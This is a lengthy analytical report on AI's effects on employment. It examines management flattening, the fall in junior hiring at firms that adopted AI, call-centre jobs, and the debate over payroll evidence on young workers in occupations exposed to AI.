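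Wider spans should, however, add little to managers' workload if AI has taken over routine coordination, and much more if firms have only cut costs. O'Reilly cites a 2026 survey of 600 engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, in which 29% had more direct reports than a year earlier and 60% spent more time communicating with team members, customers and stakeholders. Engineering teams were among the earliest heavy users of AI, so this suggests that the tools had not yet relieved their managers of much coordination. But leaders with growing teams would communicate more in any case, and the survey does not show how much time they would have spent on it without AI.

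A better test would compare firms that hired equally heavily in 2021 and 2022 but have since made different use of agents. If both groups cut managers at the same rate, AI is probably not the cause.

### Gartner's forecast at its deadline

Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle managers. No dataset measures exactly this, because nobody systematically records which cuts firms made using AI. With weeks left, the available evidence suggests it is very unlikely that the forecast will come true.

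If a fifth of organisations, with a typical number of managers, halved their management and kept their other staff, the number of managers would fall by a tenth and the average span would rise by 11%. Gallup's average span also rose by 11% between 2024 and 2025. But it would have risen by the same amount if every firm had cut a tenth of its managers to save money, or if a few very large employers had merged teams.

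Evidence from individual firms strongly suggests that fewer than a fifth of organisations have eliminated more than half of their middle managers. If a fifth had, reporters should by now have easily found many examples of cuts that large. Amazon, one of the best-known examples of flattening, asked for a reduction equivalent to about 13% of managers, and did not attribute it to AI. Cloudflare cut about 20% of all staff. Meta's teams of 50 are in a single division. In June 2026, Goldman found that the most significant changes were still concentrated among technologically advanced companies.

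A much weaker version of the forecast may have come true. Lichtenberg says Gartner predicted that one in five businesses "plan to use AI" to streamline their layers. This version covers only plans and leaves out the loss of more than half of middle managers. Korn Ferry's surveys suggest that management cuts are common enough that a fifth of organisations could have used AI in one, though the surveys do not measure this. Gartner's accompanying warning that the remaining managers would feel overwhelmed has more support.

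### What larger teams did to managers and staff

In Korn Ferry's 2026 survey, 55% of the remaining managers said they were exhausted, and 39% of workers felt directionless because of a lack of managers. But 62% of employees also had significantly heavier workloads than two years earlier, and 61% were doing the work of more than one role, so managers may be exhausted for the same reasons as everyone else. In 2025, Korn Ferry found that 72% of senior executives in the United States felt stretched beyond their capabilities, compared with 47% of their peers elsewhere. This would be expected if executives take on more work when firms remove the managers below them, but the survey does not test that explanation.

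Harter found that 97% of US managers also did work of their own, and that the median manager spent 40% of their time on it. Managers who spent less than that were more engaged than average, whatever the size of their team. Those who spent more were less engaged, and the gap grew with the number of people they managed. Team size made little difference to the engagement of managers who worked on site, but among those who worked from home or in a hybrid arrangement, those with more direct reports were less engaged.

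Employee engagement seems to depend more on regular feedback than on team size. In a Gallup analysis of about 44,000 responses, around 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, regardless of team size, compared with one in four of the others. Feedback may not account for the whole difference, because engaged employees may be more likely to find a conversation meaningful.

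Feedback still takes time, which limits how far a firm can widen spans without employees losing that feedback. Gallup suggests 15 to 30 minutes per person per week. A manager who works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of them on their own tasks has 24 hours left for managing.

| Direct reports | Weekly feedback at 15 minutes each | Weekly feedback at 30 minutes each | Share of the 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
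| 6 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 6–13% |
| 12 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 13–25% |
| 25 | 6.3 hours | 12.5 hours | 26–52% |
| 50 | 12.5 hours | 25 hours | 52–104% |

Most managers could double a team of six and still talk to everyone weekly. A manager with 50 direct reports would have to give up most of their own work, hold very short conversations or leave many people out. Harter concludes that a manager's talent matters more than team size, and that firms can let talented managers lead larger teams. Gallup has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for identifying such managers. The link between talent and engagement may well be real, though.

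Having fewer managers could also make it harder for a firm to benefit from AI. O'Reilly cites Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, in which employees whose managers actively used AI reported 17 points more value from it. Microsoft has an interest in this result because it sells AI tools, and managers who use AI may work in firms where it is more useful. But if managers' use of AI does cause the difference, a firm that removes managers because it expects AI to replace them may get less value from AI.

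Ewens and Giroud compared firms of similar size in the same industry and found that those with fewer layers promoted a smaller share of their employees each year, hired more people from outside and kept staff for less time. On average, firms promoted 18% of their employees in a year, and the estimate implies that a firm with eight layers would promote about one percentage point fewer than a similar firm with ten. Firms with fewer layers also had lower returns on their assets, despite lower overheads and higher revenue per employee. This may be because layers help firms solve problems, or because profitable firms can afford more managers. Either way, it is a reason to doubt that removing a layer always makes a firm more profitable.

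## How AI adoption reduces junior hiring within firms

The number of people a manager supervises also depends on how many juniors the firm hires. The evidence that AI is changing junior hiring is stronger than the evidence on management layers, because researchers have compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment in adopting US firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. They also explain why firms might want fewer juniors even though AI helps juniors most.

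### Why firms may need fewer of the workers AI helps most

In experiments, AI usually helps the least experienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which AI assistance raised productivity by roughly 14% on average and novices gained the most. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped less able workers more than others, and Cui and colleagues found that less experienced software developers both used AI more and gained more from it. If a junior with AI works nearly as well as a senior and costs less, one might expect firms to hire more juniors.

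But these experiments measured how well people did assigned tasks with and without AI, so they could not show whether a firm would keep giving those tasks to people. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a firm's tasks run from simple to complex. Juniors do the simpler ones and seniors do the rest, and the dividing line is the task that costs the firm the same whether a junior or a senior does it. AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do (*displacement*). It also speeds up juniors' remaining work, so the firm may need fewer of them for each task (the *productivity effect*). And because AI helps juniors more than seniors, juniors can take over some of the seniors' easier tasks (*reallocation*).

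Suppose a firm has 100 tasks, each of which takes one worker. Sixty juniors do the simpler tasks and 40 seniors do the others. AI takes over ten junior tasks, and makes juniors 25% faster and seniors 10% faster at the remaining tasks. Juniors then take over three senior tasks, which are hard for them and so take about four people.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 |
| AI takes over ten junior tasks | 50 | 40 |
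| Everyone works faster | 40 | 36 |
| Three senior tasks move to juniors | 44 | 34 |
| The firm produces 20% more | 53 | 40 |

The last row goes beyond the model, which holds the firm's output fixed, so the firm in the example needs fewer seniors too. To explain why senior employment did not fall in practice, Hosseini and Lichtinger point to changes outside the model, such as higher output at adopting firms.

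The example also assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A law firm cannot make up for a missing court filing by reviewing more documents. If one kind of task could easily replace another, the firm might respond to cheaper junior work by doing more of it, and hire more juniors. When tasks are not easy substitutes, displacement and the productivity effect both reduce the demand for juniors, and only the reallocation of tasks from seniors to juniors can raise it. Few tasks move if seniors' advantage grows quickly with difficulty, and none move if AI speeds up both groups equally. A large gain for novices lets juniors take on harder work, but it also means that the firm needs fewer of them for the work they already do.

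### How the study identified adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger followed about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025, using data that Revelio Labs compiles from online résumés and job adverts. They count the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior and the other five as senior. These juniors made up 55% of staff at the average firm and had roughly ten years of work experience on average, so the group is much broader than new graduates.

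The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one advert for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. To find these adverts, they searched nearly 200 million for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that really sought an integrator. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted one. These adopters were 3.7% of the firms studied but had 16% of the employees.

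Adopters differ greatly from other firms. They averaged 546 employees, five times as many as the rest. About half of the adopters were in information or professional services. Only 41% of adopters' staff were junior.

### What happened to juniors and seniors

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower than if it had kept following the trend at other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

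A simple difference-in-differences could confuse the effect of AI with anything else that went wrong at adopting firms in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also used a *triple difference*, which compares juniors with seniors in the same firm:

(change in juniors − change in seniors) at adopters − (change in juniors − change in seniors) at other firms

If junior employment falls by 5% and senior employment grows by 6% at adopters, while juniors grow by 1% and seniors by 3% at other firms, the triple difference is (−5 − 6) − (1 − 3), or −9 percentage points. Losing a large customer would not affect this number if it reduced junior and senior employment equally. The researchers also allowed for industry-wide shifts from juniors to seniors. The actual estimate stayed close to zero from 2018 to 2022, apart from a dip in early 2021, and then fell to about −9% within six quarters. The method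 cannot remove the effect of a cause other than AI that has affected juniors more than seniors since 2023, mainly in adopting firms.

Within adopting firms, junior employment fell most in the jobs that AI can most easily do. From late 2022 to early 2025, it fell by about 7% in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for the change in the same gap at other firms. Between 2018 and late 2022, adopters had shifted their junior staff towards exposed occupations, and the fall reversed about half of that shift. Senior employment in the same occupations kept growing. The decline was largest among juniors from mid-ranking universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

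In another test, Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date each first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment at these firms did not differ significantly from that at other firms in the eight quarters before the advert. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

This is hard to reconcile with the first result. Judging by the monthly counts of new adopters, only about 40% had posted an integrator advert by the end of 2023. If junior employment starts to fall two quarters after the advert, most adopters should not have been affected by mid-2024, when the first comparison already shows a 9% fall across all adopters. Some firms may have used AI before they advertised, but then junior employment should have fallen before the advert too. At least one of the two comparisons is probably wrong about the timing, and part of the 9% may come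 from something else that affected these firms in 2023.

### Tasks that left junior job adverts

Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked for displacement and reallocation in the text of job adverts. They used a language model to match 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to tasks in the O*NET catalogue. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI could do became rarer in junior adverts after ChatGPT's release. The decline was 15 to 17 percentage points larger for the most exposed tasks than for the least exposed. This result is only marginally significant, but they found no such decline in senior adverts.

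The study found no sign that firms had reallocated work to juniors, because tasks that mostly seniors had done before 2023 did not become more common in junior adverts. Adverts may miss some reallocation, since a junior can take on harder work after being hired without the firm changing how it advertises the job. But if adverts accurately reflect the work juniors do, juniors have lost tasks without gaining others.

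Records of how people used Claude during one week in November 2025 give the paper weaker support. In the occupations with the most junior workforces, 52% of the use that could be classified was automation, compared with 40% in those with the most senior workforces. People gave Claude simple instructions about equally often in both groups, and the gap came mainly from people in senior occupations working back and forth with it more. The records also do not show whether each user was junior or senior.

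### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

After the start of 2023, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than the trend at other firms implied. About one fewer junior left each quarter, so dismissals cannot explain the decline in junior employment. Promotions out of junior posts rose slightly, by roughly one every three years at the average adopter.

Hosseini and Lichtinger say that junior hiring fell by about 80% at firms that adopted AI, and British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* repeats the figure. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculated it by dividing the drop of four hires per quarter by 5.06, which appears to be the average number of juniors hired per quarter across all firms, most of them far smaller than the adopters. The paper's figures imply that adopters hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so the drop was closer to 25%.

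The lower figure also fits the fall in employment much better than an 80% drop in hiring would. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure leave a firm three juniors short each quarter, or 18 after six quarters, which is 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at the average adopter. If hiring had fallen by 80%, adopters would have lost about 30% of their juniors in the same time.

Firms can make cuts of this size without dismissing anyone. The average adopter loses about 12 juniors a quarter, so if it stopped replacing them, its junior workforce would shrink by 9% in about five months. The people affected are applicants who never get an offer, rather than current juniors.

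### Other explanations

Higher interest rates could have made adopters cut junior hiring if adopters were more sensitive to borrowing costs than other firms. To test this, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how firms reacted to unexpected changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021. After a surprise tightening, junior employment at adopters did not fall relative to other firms, and adopters' total employment grew slightly faster. This makes interest rates a less likely cause. But rates rose far more in 2022 and 2023 than in any of the years tested, and a firm that doesn't react to a small surprise may still freeze hiring when credit becomes much more expensive.

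The end of the pandemic hiring boom does not seem to explain the fall in junior employment at AI adopters, although many of them are technology firms. If they had over-hired juniors and then corrected, their junior employment should have risen faster than at other firms before 2023, and it did not. A shortage of junior applicants does not seem to have pushed firms into using AI either. Firms that struggle to fill posts would normally keep advertising them, but adopters posted fewer job adverts from early 2023. However, these adverts covered all levels of seniority.

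Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Working from home complicates the story, as the title of British Progress's article suggests, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners are harder to train and supervise remotely, so a firm with remote staff may prefer experienced people whether or not it uses AI. The triple difference would not remove this effect if adopters were also the firms where remote work lasted. However, remote work spread in 2020, and junior employment at adopters held up until the end of 2022. If remote work caused the decline, its effect took almost three years to appear, perhaps because the hiring boom hid it.

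The study's definition of adoption may also miss firms whose staff use AI but which never advertised for anyone to integrate it. These firms end up in the comparison group, which should make the estimated effect too small. Hosseini and Lichtinger repeated the triple difference with a wider definition that also included firms where an employee's own profile described integrating AI. This raised the number of adopters from 10,433 to 38,441, and the result was very similar. The wider definition still misses employees who use a chatbot for their own work and never mention it.

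### Evidence from Europe

The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink compared UK firms by their exposure to AI, using job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink explains that a task counts as exposed if AI could do it in about half the time, and that a firm's exposure is the average for its staff's occupations. More and less exposed firms followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release and diverged afterwards.

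According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), firms highly exposed to AI cut total employment by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Average pay in these firms rose by more than £1,300 because junior staff had become a smaller share of the workforce. Employment fell by 9.6% in high-paying firms but barely changed in low-paying ones.

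The university says the cuts were almost entirely in junior positions. That fits the two percentages only if juniors made up more than three-quarters of staff, so either "junior" covers a very broad group or senior positions also fell.

The British results support the American ones with evidence from a different country and a different measure. The British measure, exposure, covers firms that AI could affect, including some that use AI without advertising for integrators and some that have never used it, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure covers firms that deliberately brought AI in.

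Hosseini and Lichtinger also summarise two Scandinavian studies. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of those over 50 had risen slightly. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to employment records and found no effect on earnings or hours, even though workers had adopted AI quickly. A study of employed people's pay and hours can miss a fall in hiring, so the Danish result doesn't necessarily contradict the others.

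### Automation or anticipation

Junior employment began to fall only a few months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for firms to have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do junior work later. In their model, a firm that expects to dismiss a new employee in the next period includes that cost when deciding whether to hire:

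cost of a new junior = wage + hiring cost + β × dismissal cost

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts a cost that the firm will pay later. Suppose the wage is $50,000, hiring costs $5,000, dismissal costs $10,000 and β is 0.95. A junior the firm expects to keep costs $55,000, and one it expects to dismiss costs $64,500, or 17% more. If output grows with the square root of the number of juniors, a firm that expects to dismiss them will employ 27% fewer, even before AI does any of their work.

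Several facts fit the explanation that firms hire less because they expect AI to reduce the number of people they need. Mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. Some large companies publicly linked hiring decisions to AI in 2023. Reuters, for example, reported that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. Adopters also reduced hiring before they dismissed anyone, as a firm would if it expected to need fewer people later. Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test the explanation directly.

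Klein Teeselink offered a similar explanation in the interview with Singh, but put more weight on uncertainty. Firms that do not know whether they will need people in a few years may hold back on hiring even if they have not automated anything. If firms cut hiring because they overestimated AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger expect the decline to be temporary. Firms that held back because they were uncertain might also start hiring again once they knew what AI could do.

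Junior adverts stopped listing tasks exposed to AI, which suggests that firms were not only delaying hiring, because a firm that still needed people for those tasks would probably keep listing them. AI has also improved a great deal since the data end in March 2025, so hiring cuts that were premature in 2023 may be justified by now, which makes a rebound less likely.

Automation can also make the remaining junior jobs harder to get. Among jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey found early evidence that pay rises when the exposed tasks are the easy ones and falls, by comparison, when they are the hard ones. A job that loses its easy tasks demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it. A firm could therefore advertise as many jobs as before, but at a slightly higher level, leaving new graduates with fewer to apply for.

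### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because customer support is one of the jobs in which researchers found that AI helped novices most. If each worker handles 14% more calls, a call centre needs about 12% fewer staff when the number of calls stays the same, and as many as before when calls also rise by 14%.

Higher call volume seems to have offset much of the gain from AI in many companies. Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) covers 321 customer service managers. In October 2025, 20% had cut staff because of AI, while 55% had stable staffing and were handling more customers.

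The number of call-centre workers worldwide has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release, but has since stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing.

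That timing is consistent with AI being a cause but does not prove it. Companies may also have moved customers to apps and websites, and Revelio did not compare call centres that use AI with those that don't.

By contrast, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, May 2026) reports that overseas call-centre employment was still growing rapidly. This includes the Philippines, which should be one of the countries most at risk. Contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, and employed 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

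The sources probably differ partly because they count different things. The Philippine figure includes business services other than call centres, and companies that move work to a country to save money can raise employment there while reducing it elsewhere. Total employment is also a poor measure of entry-level hiring, because a firm could add experienced staff for complicated cases while hiring fewer people without experience.

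According to Revelio Labs, call centres have long given people in middle- and lower-income countries a dependable first step into formal office jobs. Of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

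### Fewer juniors for each manager

Suppose a firm has ten managers and 80 juniors, a span of eight juniors per manager. If it employs 9% fewer juniors, about 73 remain and the span falls to 7.3. The firm has to cut managers as well to keep the span at eight.

| | Before | Juniors cut by 9% | One manager fewer | Two managers fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 80 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Managers | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
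| Span | 8 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Managers' share of staff | 11% | 12% | 11% | 10% |

Hiring fewer juniors therefore makes flattening harder. The average span in Gallup's surveys rose by 11% between 2024 and 2025. A firm that lost 9% of its juniors would have to remove 18% of its managers to widen its spans by that much.

The effect is smaller where managers also supervise experienced staff. If 40 of the 80 direct reports were juniors, a 9% cut in juniors would lower the span from 8 to 7.6 reports per manager. This case is probably more realistic, because juniors were 41% of staff at adopting firms.

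Hosseini and Lichtinger's results do not show whether adopters also cut managers, because their senior group includes both managers and experienced employees who manage no one. A firm that removed five managers and hired five senior engineers would have the same number of senior employees.

Whether a firm can do without the tenth manager depends partly on what replaces the juniors. If each junior takes five hours of a manager's week, seven fewer juniors free 35 hours a week, almost a full-time manager. But if AI agents do those juniors' work, someone has to review it, and 35 hours of review a week would cancel the saving.

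The time saved is also spread thinly across managers, because the juniors who leave and are not replaced come from different teams. The firm could end up with seven teams of seven and three of eight, with none of its ten managers having lost more than one person. It would have to merge teams before it could remove a manager.

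## Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI

If other firms recruit the young workers whom AI-adopting firms no longer hire, the number of young people in the affected occupations need not fall. Payroll records from many firms can show whether it has. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

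### What the payroll records contain

ADP handles payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in the missing titles from the same person's other records where they could. Compared with the whole US economy, the sample has more large firms, more manufacturers and wholesalers, and more people in occupations exposed to AI.

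The researchers measured exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task in the O*NET catalogue is to language models, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are in one of the two least exposed. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) also lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

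The groups contain equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of employees. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38.3% of the employees and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the study's main results monthly on its Canaries Dashboard.

### How the 19% is calculated

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI, so the records show no sign of widespread job losses. But employment fell by about 2% among 22- to 25-year-olds, while it rose in every older age group.

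That small fall hides two larger changes. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If 1,000 young people had worked in each set of occupations in November 2022, there would now be 890 in the exposed set and 1,100 in the other. The exposed set would have needed 1,100 to keep pace, so it is 210 short:

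1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

The share of jobs that disappeared is therefore 11%, not 19%. Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If those occupations grew unusually fast, for example because restaurants and hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic, then 19% is too high an estimate of AI's effect.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10%, so the number of 22- to 25-year-olds per mid-career colleague also fell by about 19%. These occupations now have fewer beginners to supervise and potentially promote later.

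The employment gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, annual hiring and departure rates at firms in the sample have fallen for workers of every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell more. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same pattern at firms that had adopted AI.

Pay has changed little with exposure to AI. Base pay followed similar trends across ages and levels of exposure, and starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which make up much of what people earn in some of the most exposed jobs.

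### Why the first version said 13%

The original version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline. The figure rose to 19% partly because the gap widened and partly because the method of measuring it changed.

The 13% came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm, which excluded anything that affected all of a firm's young workers equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple ratio because it requires no modelling choices. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months.

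| Data up to | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Within firms, as first published | 13% |
| September 2025 | Within firms, as published in November 2025 | 16% |
| July 2025 | Simple ratio | 15% |
| June 2026 | Simple ratio | 19% |
| June 2026 | Within firms, original sample rules | 5%, not significant |
| June 2026 | Within firms, looser sample rules | 7% |

The last two rows show that the estimate from the original measure has shrunk. Between the two versions, the researchers matched ADP's job codes to exposure scores more accurately and filled in missing codes. The appendix's August 2025 estimate for the most exposed group converts to 11%, so the like-for-like fall is from 11% to 5%. The estimate for the second most exposed group stayed at 10–12%.

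The two measures can differ widely and both be correct. Suppose a software company has 90 young employees in exposed occupations and 10 in others, while a hospital has 10 in exposed occupations and 90 in others. The software company then cuts both groups by 20%, and the hospital increases both by 10%. The exposed occupations now have 83 young workers and the others have 107, a gap of 22% by the simple ratio. The original measure would show no gap, because both groups changed by the same percentage within each firm.

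The within-firm measure correctly excludes the software company's cuts if higher interest rates caused them, but it misses a real effect if AI led the company to hire fewer young people in every role. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the sensitivity of these estimates "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

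### Automating and complementary use

If AI is responsible for job losses among young workers, the losses should be largest in occupations where people use it to do tasks in a worker's place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and records whether the user delegated the task or worked on it with the model.

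Occupations where AI was used more to automate work lost more young workers. An occupation one standard deviation above the average in automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and about four points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds. The difference was small for older workers. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young people's employment, but employment of 41- to 49-year-olds grew about 2.4 points faster where it was common. Newer releases of the index, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results.

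This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously hit automated occupations hardest and spare older workers. But people may hand tasks to Claude because the tasks are simple, and firms often give simple tasks to juniors. The occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks could then be the ones that rely on junior work, and these might have lost young workers for other reasons. The regression also does not control for education, which matters a great deal.

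ADP's data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which firms had adopted AI. They grouped states by how much their residents used Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. States where people use Claude heavily probably also have more technology companies, so this comparison has many of the same weaknesses as the national one.

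### Interest rates

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, make the case for interest rates in *Looking for the Ladder*. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the dates they rely on. Nearly half of the fall in employment of young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let firms build ChatGPT into their own software in March 2023, and launched a version with security guarantees for companies that August. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

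Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million US job adverts and found that those for the most exposed occupations peaked earlier still, in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates in 40 years that March. Adverts for junior and senior jobs then fell roughly in parallel, which would be surprising if firms were replacing juniors in particular. They also found that 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with under 2% in the least exposed, were in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

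The two sides draw opposite conclusions from a 2020 paper by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which estimated how employment in different occupations reacts to changes in monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its estimates for each occupation and found that occupations more exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity reduced the estimated employment loss among young workers in the most exposed occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

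That control is weaker than it looks because the estimates predate 2020, mainly capture effects on industries that produce goods, and do not distinguish young workers from others. They may be of little use in explaining how a consulting firm cut its graduate intake in 2022.

Timing is a better argument against interest rates as the main cause. Rates peaked and then fell, but the gap kept widening until at least June 2026. In *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses in exposed industries by mid-2025.

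Both sides have conceded something about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they controlled for changes affecting whole firms, and concluded that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet wrote only about events up to 2025 and did not rule out later effects. The remaining dispute is mostly about the fall since 2024, which interest rates explain poorly.

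### Declines that began before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculated the number of people claiming unemployment insurance as a share of those employed in their last occupation, for each US state and month. People in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than people in occupations like construction. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and had vanished in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk for exposed workers rose from its low point in early 2022 but levelled off after the release, when an effect of AI should have increased it further.

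Frank and colleagues also found that the shrinking advantage followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The period after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect when their model left out the interest rate, but it explained almost nothing more once the model let exposed occupations react differently to that rate. However, rates rose in the months around ChatGPT's release and stayed high well afterwards, so the two effects would be hard to separate statistically.

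Data on benefit claims mostly miss the workers at issue, because the gap in the payroll data comes from firms hiring fewer beginners, and people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared months, in some cases a year, before ChatGPT was released. This evidence is harder to dismiss than the claims data because it covers new entrants and shows a difference that began too early for AI to have caused it.

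They also used university syllabuses to measure how much of a graduate's education covered material that language models can handle. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this material found their first job sooner, and those of them who entered highly exposed occupations earned more. This is evidence against the idea that AI has devalued what students learn, but it is only suggestive because the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier and Revelio Labs estimates the salaries with a model.

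Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT, but argue that the pandemic explains the early difference. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022 it was back to its 2018–2019 level. If the decline had only reversed a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

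The same figures can support the sceptics, because the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over five points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or a little under five a year. If AI caused the later part, it must have taken over at about the time the previous cause ran out and produced a fall of about the same speed. That is possible, but a slow change that began around 2020 and affects young people in office jobs would explain the steady pace more simply.

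### Remote work

Remote work could explain the link between AI exposure and the share of juniors among new hires, because it spread in 2020 and makes beginners harder to train. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues for this explanation using online career profiles and job adverts. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the paper finds that the link no longer holds once the analysis also accounts for how many adverts in each occupation offer remote work.

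Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's data and got the opposite result. The table shows how much the share of junior workers among new hires changed between 2019 and 2025 for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI.

| | Each measured alone | Both measured together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 points | −1.52 points |
| Remote work | −0.32 points | +0.59 points |

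When the analysis includes both measures, AI exposure predicts a larger fall and remote work no longer predicts one. The two studies used different data and defined juniors differently, one by job level and the other by age, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. In ADP's data, the fall associated with AI exposure had already reached 0.64 points in 2022, more than 40% of its size in 2025. This casts some doubt on the AI explanation, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022.

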